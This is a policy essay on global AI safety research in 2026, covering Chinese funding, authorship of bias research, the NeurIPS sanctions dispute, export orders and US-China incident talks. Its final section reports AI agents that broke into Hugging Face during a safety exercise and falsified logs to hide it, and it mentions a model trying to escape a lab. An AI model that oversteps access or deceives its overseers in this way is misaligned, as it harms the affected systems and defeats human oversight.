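The doubters of 2023 were largely right about careers. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, a writer who has lived in Beijing describes meeting many talented people there who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but had nowhere to do it, apart from poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of jobs. The writer calls worrying about AI "more of a hobby" in China, whereas it can be a well-paid profession in London or San Francisco.

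China has more than 500 billionaires, but little of its private wealth goes to causes like AI safety. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67% of the American total. Health and education together received more than 60% of Chinese donations. Independent safety groups in the West have often depended on a few rich people with unusual interests, which corporate donors are less likely to have.

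The law also gives companies reason to be cautious. China's 2016 Charity Law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and favours causes the state already recognises. A company knows that funding a school is acceptable, but it has to guess whether the same is true of research into the risk of AI escaping human control.

Foreign money could make up the difference only with official approval. Another 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese non-profits went from receiving 80–90% of their funding from abroad to receiving 80–90% of it from Chinese sources within a few years.

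In China, the government decides whether a group is eligible for foreign grants, so a Western foundation could open its grants to every country and still be unable to fund an independent group in Beijing. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250–600 million a year to AI safety, and thinks the Chinese government would be unlikely to let much foreign money in even if it fully accepted the case for the research.

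In China, state-backed institutions do most of the safety research, and all of them have other tasks too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to specialising. It has a programme for safe and trustworthy AI and accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database, but it also develops its own family of language models. This helps its safety research because the safety staff work near people who train large models, but they also have to compete with capability research for the same budget and computers.

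The main concern raised in ChinaTalk is that a state-centred field leaves little room for unconventional ideas. A graduate in the West can join a small non-profit and spend years on a question that neither the government nor any large company considers important, as was once the case with loss of control. A Chinese graduate usually needs a supervisor or an official programme that already accepts the subject. Foreign partners will therefore mostly deal with universities and state laboratories, to which research-security rules apply most strictly.

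### Authorship in AI bias research

For the rest of the world, the most useful recent count covers a neighbouring field, research on bias in AI. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) studied 692 publications, nearly all from 2015 to early 2026. They searched five large databases and the proceedings of the main conference on fairness, followed citations to find more papers, and checked each paper by hand. They recorded the countries of all the authors and, separately, the country of the first author, who usually leads the work.

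| Country | Papers with any author there | Papers with the first author there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 389 | 337 |
| Britain | 79 | 47 |
| China | 60 | 51 |
| Germany | 60 | 39 |
| Italy | 27 | 18 |
| India | 25 | 20 |

American institutions had an author on 56% of the papers and led almost half. The study gives Britain 79 papers in one passage and 70 in another, but the difference does not affect the overall picture. India contributed 3.6%, the most of any country in South Asia, Africa and Latin America, the regions Shrestha and colleagues call underrepresented. They also cite a study of fairness in medical AI in which 82.2% of authors were from high-income countries.

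Joint papers follow a similar pattern. Americans wrote 29 papers with British colleagues, 17 with Canadians, 14 with Germans and 13 with Chinese. After the United States, China's most frequent partner was Britain, with five papers. Poorer countries hardly appear in the joint papers.

Researchers in India and China led at least 80% of the papers on which they appeared, compared with about 60% for those in Britain. This is encouraging because it means that Indian researchers were rarely junior partners who supplied data for someone else's study. But only five of India's 25 papers had a first author elsewhere, so teams abroad seldom brought Indian colleagues into their own projects.

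Indian researchers also lack an obvious centre to join. India, Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong all contributed to several branches of the field, but none had a leading institution, and their work seems to be spread thinly across many places. A student in Delhi who wants to study bias may have to find a single interested professor, rather than apply to a well-known group as a student of AI safety in Shanghai can.

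The United States dominates research on bias, and poorer countries are almost absent from it, even though governments do not usually present this research as a way to beat a rival. If safety research turns out to be equally concentrated, national framing need not be the cause.

The figures probably exaggerate the gap somewhat. The databases favour publications in English and journals from richer countries, so a paper in Portuguese or in a regional African journal could easily be missing. The search terms centred on "bias" and "decision-making", which authors elsewhere may not use. Shrestha and colleagues think better coverage would change the size of the imbalance but not its direction, and they are probably right, given how large the differences are.

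Safety research still needs a country-by-country count. Concordia's database includes only Chinese work, and Bucknall and colleagues counted the foreign partners of American safety researchers, so neither can show how much Brazil or Kenya contributes. A good count would use one definition of safety for every country, include publications in several languages, and compare each country's share of safety papers with its share of machine-learning papers.

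### Obstacles for smaller research communities

The bias study itself came from a small research community. Three of its five authors work only at the Center for Artificial Intelligence Research Nepal, a fourth works in India, and the fifth divides his time between the Nepali centre and MIT. In earlier work in Nepal, the group found forms of bias in language models that tests from elsewhere did not fully capture. It has also built a public online atlas of the field, and anyone can submit a missing paper.

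The centre could do this work because a study of publications needs databases and patience rather than expensive chips. Under the usual counting rule, its paper would also count towards the American total because of the MIT address. Such double appointments give researchers access to a rich university's library and colleagues, but they make a poor country's contribution harder to see.

Computing power limits what such groups can study, and the definition of frontier safety can exclude the work they are able to do. Concordia found little Chinese research on interpretability partly because its database excludes work on smaller models, which interpretability researchers often use. The same rule would exclude much of the research a laboratory in Nairobi or Lima could afford. A method for understanding a small model may later help with a large one, so it makes little sense to treat the researchers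 who developed it as outside the field.

Safety research is harder to do and to report when it concerns a language other than English. A researcher who tests a chatbot in Nepali has to write the test questions, find reviewers who can judge them, and explain the results in English to readers who cannot check the examples, while someone who tests the same chatbot in English can download an existing test. Funders could reduce this disadvantage by paying for translation and for test sets in other languages.

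Visa problems tend to affect students more than professors. A professor can publish without attending a conference if the rules allow it, but a student often depends on meeting future employers there. This may give Singapore an advantage as a host for researchers from Asia, because it is closer for most of them and both Chinese and American experts already go there, although a nearby meeting does not help students much if it does not lead to a job.

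Programmes that train people in these regions should report what their graduates are doing two or three years later, and in which country. A programme that sends all its best students to London has helped those students, and probably AI safety as well, but it has done less for the research community at home.

### What "safety" should include

Researchers disagree about whether AI safety should cover only catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics and loss of control, or also everyday harms to particular groups. The definition affects who can take part, because everyday harms are easier to study without access to the most advanced models.

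Those who want a broad definition of AI safety can point to harm that has already happened. Shrestha and colleagues cite medical systems that recommended scans too rarely for Black patients, and a program used in American courts that overestimated the risk that Black defendants would reoffend. They also argue that one country's standard of fairness can fail in another. Direct eye contact suggests confidence in much of the West but can seem disrespectful in Japan, so software that scores job interviews by American standards could penalise a polite Japanese applicant.

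A government in Africa or South Asia may also be able to do more about such failures. It can refuse to buy a faulty medical system, but it has little influence over how a company in California trains its next model. If the international research agenda covers only problems in how such companies train models, people in those regions may reasonably see little reason to join.

Supporters of a narrow definition answer that a catastrophe would harm those countries too, and that few people are working to prevent one. They also argue that if every study of an unreliable or unfair system counted as safety research, a large total would be little evidence that anyone was studying loss of control. Concordia limited its database to frontier models to get a clearly defined set of papers.

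A broad definition can also let governments present censorship as safety, as Remler's criticism of China's framework suggests. Human Rights in China's *digital rights report july 2026* (2026) cites research which found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

Narrowing the definition reduces this danger but does not remove it. Concordia's frontier database includes FLAMES, a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that checks models for harmful behaviour and for Chinese values such as harmony. A foreign partner would still have to read the questions before deciding whether to take part.

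Both sides of the dispute, those who fear catastrophe and those who worry about local harm, include people in the West and elsewhere. Nearly half of the leading work on bias came from the United States. In China, Concordia promotes research on extreme risks, while a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. One objection to that ranking is that an unlikely disaster can still deserve attention if it would be severe and preparations take years.

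*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers the effects of AI on society and loss of control in separate sections of its chapter on risk assessment. This is a sensible way to organise an agenda, though it leaves funders to decide how to divide the money between them.

A broader definition is unlikely to bring in more countries by itself, since bias research already has one and remains heavily American. It would have to come with grants that institutions in poorer countries can receive and manage. Some projects would also satisfy both people concerned with local harms and people concerned with misuse. For example, a researcher in Kathmandu might find that a model refuses to explain in English how to make a poison but does so in Nepali. That failure affects local users and could help an attacker anywhere.

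## Conference rules and access to models and chips, 2026

A researcher who finds such a failure needs somewhere to publish it and access to the model for long enough to study it. American rules interfered with both in 2026. In March NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, announced that it would refuse papers from institutions under US sanctions, then withdrew most of the rule four days later. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

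### Four days in March

A foundation in California runs NeurIPS, so American law applies to it wherever the conference meets. On 23 March the foundation published its handbook for the December 2026 meeting in Sydney. The handbook said that the law prohibited "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, for people representing sanctioned institutions, and that NeurIPS therefore could not accept their papers. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis, reproduces the passage and points out its link to a general search tool of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions. The tool covers several lists with very different legal effects. The Wire China reported that it includes dozens of Chinese organisations, among them large telecommunications companies and the AI firms Megvii and CloudWalk.

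NeurIPS had applied similar restrictions before, but usually case by case after accepting a paper, according to Caixin reporting cited in UDN's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*. The new check came at submission, so one author at a listed company could disqualify a paper before anyone had read it. This gave the other authors a reason to leave that colleague out.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), a national society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March by urging Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and to send it no papers. Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* quotes the CCF's threat to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended venues unless the conference corrected the rule. The next day the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for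 following US sanctions policy*.

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national science body, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer fund scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. It would also stop counting that year's NeurIPS papers as representative achievements when researchers applied for its projects.

NeurIPS backed down soon afterwards, as Baptista reported for Reuters. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a tool much broader than its legal obligations because of a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. The order of events suggests that Chinese pressure hurried the correction, but NeurIPS's explanation may also be true, since researchers outside China were complaining too.

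The conference had good reason to fear a boycott by reviewers. In 2025 it relied on more than 20,000 of them and over 1,600 area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee groups of papers. Submissions had more than doubled, from just under 9,500 in 2020 to over 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. A conference can make up for lost papers by accepting a larger share of the rest, but losing reviewers means more work for those who remain or worse reviews.

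Some researchers had already refused to serve. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng of Tencent, who turned down senior roles, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review any papers, though she had no tie to a listed institution and was not a citizen of a sanctioned country. She welcomed the correction the next day but still objected to American control over academic publishing.

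### What sanctions law requires of a publisher

Much of the confusion came from mixing up three American lists:

| List | Department | What it restricts | Effect on a conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Treasury | Almost all dealings with Americans; it also freezes assets | NeurIPS refuses the paper |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies | Treasury | Americans' trading in the companies' securities | None |
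| Entity List | Commerce | Supply of American technology | None for ordinary peer review, as the department clarified in the IEEE dispute of 2019 |

Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the list that restricts securities trading, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. Under that rule, Americans may not buy the companies' shares but may review their employees' papers. The first handbook treated every organisation in the search tool as if it were on the much stricter SDN list.

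Caixin reported that Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision were on the SDN list itself. If so, the correction of 27 March would not have helped them. ICLR's practice suggests that Caixin was wrong, at least about Huawei. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference run by an American non-profit, accepted a combined 447 papers from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent in 2026, according to cnyes' *AI研究格局巨變*.

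The revised rule still excludes some people. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars papers from anyone on the SDN list and from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". Global Times counts 873 Chinese entities on that list. "Affiliated" could mean only current employees or also include a student who once spent a summer at a listed institution. A doctoral student in the United States told Caixin that he faced "soft limits" when looking for work because he had interned at a Chinese institution that was later sanctioned. The revision, which was meant to correct a legal error, also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department.

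Even this narrower rule may be stricter than the law requires. No court has decided whether peer review counts as a prohibited service. In 2004 OFAC dropped a requirement that journals get government permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes, which allowed IEEE journals to continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran and Cuba. But that change concerned embargoes on countries, not bans on named organisations, so it may not protect a paper from an SDN.

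A more recent settlement, from 2024, supports the same conclusion but does not resolve the question. In it, OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at certain public conferences if, among other conditions, no payments or technical assistance were involved. Reviewing involves more than speaking, since referees send detailed advice and authors revise their work in response. The law also exempts trade in finished information, such as a published article, but that exemption may not cover help in producing it.

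Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have said whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. It would be useful for any conference to disclose this, because authors could then tell whether the law required a restriction or the conference's lawyers were being cautious. Without a ruling from OFAC, the NeurIPS foundation could change its interpretation again.

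### What the change of wording shows

The law did not change between 23 and 27 March. The handbook's wording alone determined whether a Huawei researcher could submit a paper, so the exclusion of companies like Huawei was a choice by the foundation and its advisers. Studies of how sanctions affect collaboration should therefore examine both the law and how universities, publishers and companies apply it.

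After correcting the wording, NeurIPS said its policy was consistent with that of earlier years, but CAST kept its measures and some Chinese scientists still planned to stay away. A change in the law cannot explain why these effects continued, so the explanation must lie in the dispute itself, including the Chinese bodies' response to it.

That response makes it hard to isolate the effect of words. A former area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit because doing so might look "politically incorrect" in China and damage their careers. These researchers may have felt insulted by NeurIPS, but they also feared being judged at home. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in several regions and companies with different priorities.

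The dispute is even weaker evidence about the framing of AI safety. The handbook gave legal compliance as its reason and did not present safety as a national advantage or a shared problem. Its rule also gave researchers at listed companies a practical reason to stay away, whatever the tone. The foundation withdrew the rule before the paper deadline in May, so the four days can show how people reacted to the threat of exclusion but not what happens when a conference turns papers away.

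The first NeurIPS handbook would have affected some people in AI safety whom other meetings were trying to attract. Huawei staff contributed to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a global research agenda that came out of a meeting in Singapore that May. Under the first handbook, they could not have submitted the resulting research to NeurIPS.

### Whether Chinese researchers came back

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology but explained them more gently. On 31 March it said that submitting a paper was a legitimate academic right and that it would attach no political or moral meaning to the choice, according to UDN's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*. Scholars could still attend with other funding. Those with 2026 papers could ask the national society in their field to assess the work, and CAST would accept the result. CAST continued to give full recognition to NeurIPS papers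 up to 2025 and left open how it would treat papers from 2027 onwards.

The measures were still in place in mid-April, and there is no sign that CAST withdrew them before the December meeting. They covered only CAST's own money and projects, so they were narrower than a ban. But a doctoral student who hears senior colleagues call a conference politically risky may not check the exact terms. CAST also began talking to organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive, which could draw papers away from NeurIPS for much longer than a year.

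No count of Chinese submissions, acceptances or attendance for 2026 appears to have been published before the meeting opened. For NeurIPS 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the think tank Carnegie China traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors with papers. Segye Ilbo's *"최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상"* reports that 40.6% worked in China and 34.2% in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27% and 46%.

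The sample may be biased because it includes only authors whose education and employment the researchers could establish. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* notes that this depended on detailed public profiles. Still, an analysis of papers also put China ahead of the United States in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* estimates that mainland institutions produce only 12% to 15% of accepted papers, which looks much too low compared with these counts.

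A large boycott should be visible against this baseline. If Chinese authors made up 40% of the total and a quarter of them stayed away, while everyone else behaved as before, their share would fall to 30/90, or 33%. Comparing this with their share at other conferences in the same year would show whether the fall was specific to NeurIPS. At ICLR 2026, institutions in mainland China contributed to 43.7% of accepted papers and American institutions to 31.9%. Authors who had planned to submit to NeurIPS might send the same work elsewhere, which would complicate the comparison.

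The case of IJCAI, another AI conference, suggests that official disapproval in China may have less effect than visa problems. The CCF had lowered IJCAI's ranking, yet Chinese researchers still submitted the most papers in 2026, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Many then could not attend because of visa problems. Counting NeurIPS papers could therefore fail to show a fall in attendance, and counting attendees could overstate the size of a boycott.

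Chinese researchers also continued to help organise the conference. A Peking University researcher was a tutorial chair in 2026, and someone from the Chinese company Ant Group helped chair the track on evaluations and datasets. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that Liu Tie-Yan, head of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was due to give an invited talk in Sydney and would be the first person from a university or research institute in mainland China to do so at the main venue. This shows that NeurIPS wanted a prominent Chinese scientist there and that he was willing to come, but it is weak evidence of what students did.

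Holding the main meeting in Australia, with satellite meetings in Paris and Atlanta, may also have helped people who struggle to get American visas. Roudi, who was born in Iran, said he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because of the time these visa applications take. Meeting outside the United States can remove that obstacle, but others may remain, and the foundation must still obey American sanctions.

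### The June order

The NeurIPS rule depended on where people worked, but a much broader US government restriction depended on nationality. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the order included its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department's letter.

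The government cited national security but did not give Anthropic the details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026). A jailbreak can justify a quick suspension if the model could help an attacker do serious harm. It is a weaker explanation for why Americans could keep using the model, since they can misuse it too. The choice of law may explain this, since export controls give the department power over what reaches foreigners, including foreigners in the United States, but not over ordinary use by citizens.

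The directive did not require a complete shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains, but Anthropic turned off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A customer with a Chicago billing address may be Canadian, and a company account may serve people of twenty nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

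The terms Anthropic quoted contain no exemption for research or for allies. Read literally, they excluded British government evaluators and Chinese military engineers alike. This is a large change from 2024, when the British institute tested an Anthropic model before its public release. The terms also excluded Anthropic's own foreign safety staff, some of whom might have helped fix the jailbreak.

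How much a researcher loses therefore depends on whether a rule uses nationality, ownership or institutional ties:

| Person | June order on Anthropic's models | Ban on Chinese-controlled companies | NeurIPS's corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| British evaluator in London | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chinese student at a Californian university | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Singaporean employee of a Chinese-owned company | Barred | Barred through the employer | Allowed unless the company is, or is affiliated with, an SDN |

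The suspension was temporary, but even a short one can damage a study. If a team loses access after testing half its prompts, it may have to start again on another version, because a developer can change the safeguards in the meantime. Foreign institutes also have to consider that the government could repeat the order. An allied institute that wants reliable access would need a written agreement that stays in force under such an order, or an exemption in the order for named evaluators.

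### Company bans and distillation

Developers had already restricted users in China without being told to by the US government. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other places it does not serve. It cited legal and security risks, including distillation and the possibility that the Chinese government could make such companies share data.

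A ban based on ownership applies to safety staff at a Chinese company's overseas office, even though they may work under another country's laws and on harmless questions. It does not apply to a Chinese citizen at a British university. Location rules already block most official access for researchers based in China. Some could use a foreign collaborator's account, but this may break the provider's terms and puts the collaborator at risk, so a careful supervisor would forbid it.

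Accusations of distillation, which continued in September 2026, give companies a further reason to watch for unusual use. This can affect safety researchers anywhere, because some of their work looks similar from the company's side. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in a fraction *p* of attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs *n* attempts, where

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.95, so *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small.

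Testing for a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 queries. Someone copying a model also sends many systematic queries and saves the answers. A company that limits all heavy use would stop both the testing and the copying, and a researcher at an unfamiliar university would probably find it harder to get an exception than one at Stanford.

Companies could better distinguish safety researchers from people trying to copy a model by registering research projects in advance and agreeing with each team on the number of queries and how it will store the results. A team studying rare failures often needs only a score and a few examples, while someone training a copy needs the full answers. An American company might still reject a registered Chinese university, but the same arrangement would help researchers in Brazil, Kenya or India who look suspicious only because the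 company does not know them.

### Chips and exports from both sides

Chip controls limit the experiments that researchers can run on their own machines. The case for these controls is based on keeping a national lead in training powerful models, but safety researchers need the same chips to run and retrain large models. A US chip rule of November 2026 also affects data centres in third countries, which matters to smaller research communities because their members often rent computing power abroad.

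The details of such a rule determine which safety researchers it affects. If it is based on where chips are located, a laboratory in an excluded country may still rent computing time elsewhere. If it is based on who owns the data centre, the laboratory can change supplier. If it is based on the final user, every supplier must identify its customers and may decide that small ones are not worth the paperwork. A research exemption would work best with a low computing limit and no individual licence, since a university group with a three-month project cannot wait six months for permission.

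China restricts exports too. It can bar citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten industrial or technological security, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). In October 2026 it introduced controls on AI exports. Together, these rules could make an ordinary exchange risky for a Chinese scientist who is unsure whether some code or an unpublished model counts as a controlled export. The scientist may risk being unable to travel, while a foreign partner risks a delayed project.

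The danger is greatest for joint projects that share working materials before publication. Two teams can reduce it by publishing their code and then downloading the public version, if the rules exempt published work. They could also exchange only test questions and scores. Both slow the work, and neither helps when the project studies a model that one side cannot release.

These controls affect a field in which researchers were already moving between countries less. Of the NeurIPS 2025 authors in the Carnegie sample with first degrees from China, 69% worked there, up from 57% in 2022. The report gives better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules as likely reasons. By contrast, only about 10% of the 411 Indian graduates in the sample still worked in India. Chip access may matter more to India than the conference dispute did, because researchers are unlikely to return to a country where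 they cannot run their experiments.

### What open-weight models leave possible

Researchers who lose access to a company's service can still use models whose weights they have downloaded. They can query these models as often as they like without the developer seeing the queries. They can also read a model's internal activity, switch parts of it off, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards disappear, all of which chat services rarely permit. Two teams with the same weights and software can repeat each other's experiments even if their governments forbid them to meet.

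A ban cannot remove model weights that researchers have already downloaded. A team in London using such weights could have continued its study after the June order, while one that relied on Fable 5 had to stop. For long projects, this reliability may matter more than a modest difference in ability.

Computing power limits what they can do. The memory needed just to hold a model is:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

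A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. A model with 400 billion takes 800 gigabytes, which requires at least ten 80-gigabyte chips, not counting the extra memory it uses while running. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces this to 200 gigabytes and at least three chips. But compression can change a model's behaviour, so a safety test on the compressed version may not describe the original. Retraining a model takes several times more memory than running it. Open weights therefore help a small university most when its research question can be studied on a small model.

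Western and non-aligned safety researchers benefit from Chinese companies' decisions to release model weights. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had changed practices across the industry, and most of the Chinese models that American government testers examined were downloadable. If Beijing's export controls discouraged future releases, these researchers could keep the old models, but those would gradually become less useful.

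Open models cannot fully replace access to closed ones. They trail the best closed systems, and commercial services usually have filters and monitoring that downloaded weights lack. A jailbreak found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one, but confirming this requires testing the closed model. For a problem like the suspected weakness in Fable 5, foreign researchers could develop attacks and defences on open models, but someone with access to Fable 5 would have to run the final tests.

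## Government talks and new international bodies, 2024–2026

Researchers can keep working with downloaded models without their governments' help, but only a government can exempt a foreign scientist from an export order or assure a rival country that an AI agent probing its networks escaped by accident. The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2024, let them lapse, and resumed them in 2026. Meanwhile, India, the UN and China offered forums that many more countries could join.

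### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting opened a channel but produced no concrete cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates. The US sent technical experts, led by Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. This explains why the meeting went poorly, but not why two years passed without another, and the change of US president probably mattered at least as much.

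The two countries did agree on one point in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither side made its own restraint depend on the other's. Diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each side already had reasons to follow. The statement therefore required no inspectors, but it also created no joint work for scientists.

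A new American model helped to revive the talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead it set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations protect their systems. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations were Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

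After President Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state groups. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a dialogue, but described its purpose more broadly. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesman said that the two powers should promote AI's development and improve its governance for the common good. Bessent's description was closer to the security framing, with criminals and terrorists as the threat.

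Researchers at Fudan University, citing Reuters, noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI talks. These teams already met often, so they offered a more reliable channel than the diplomats and science officials involved in 2024. The Fudan researchers expected the discussions to lean towards export controls as a result. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks entirely. If a joint safety study becomes part of a trade negotiation, either side can hold it back until the other makes a trade concession, such as buying more soybeans.

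### The two texts from Washington

Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of certain AI incidents that threatened national security. The leaders then agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the American account of the outcomes, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account.

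| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
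| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such agreement |

Trump had announced the new term, "super intelligence", on 22 September, and he wrote after the talks that Xi seemed to like it. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. A foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the US choice of words, and kept using the term "artificial intelligence".

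The two governments reached agreement despite disagreeing over the name, but the name could still cause practical problems. A Chinese official who took "super intelligence" literally might think that an "SI incident" excluded an ordinary AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. The Americans presumably mean any AI system, since Trump's order kept the existing legal definition. One sentence in the channel's rules would clarify this.

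Neither government's passage on AI mentions joint studies, research visas, funding or access to models. An exchange of views is at most coordination. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Shenzhen

In early November, Bessent came closer to proposing scientific cooperation. He said the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two sides could start with published material, since the network of safety institutes has released its guidance on testing and Chinese laboratories have released tests of their own. But the exchange would need to include practising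 evaluators as well as officials.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Beijing protested, but the meeting in Shenzhen went ahead on 19 November and lasted an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A new restriction therefore need not end contact between leaders, but it may more easily deter a university administrator deciding whether to approve a joint project.

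Bessent announced the main result on television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for joint efforts to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, which is broader and less specific than Bessent's version. Without a common text, researchers cannot tell what either military has promised or design a way to check it.

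In the same interview Bessent used all three ways of talking about AI safety. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, he said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that Chinese models were dangerous, and insisted that human control of major military operations had nothing to do with competition. A finance minister can treat these as separate subjects, but a Chinese evaluator invited by that minister's government to compare testing methods would probably consider them together.

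Trump said the countries would work together on "moderate regulations for safety purposes", while repeating that whoever wins in AI wins. The accounts from Shenzhen describe a conversation between leaders rather than a working session of the dialogue due in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the two leaders would next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

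### What would count as an incident

The September texts do not define an AI incident, and specialists disagree about where to set the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

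The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face shows how the choice of trigger affects which incidents would require a notice. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If they had broken into a Chinese company's network in the same way, Triolo's trigger would have required a notice, but Chan's might not have unless the break-in did serious damage. A model that tried and failed to escape from a laboratory would probably not require a notice under either trigger, although safety researchers could learn a lot from the attempt.

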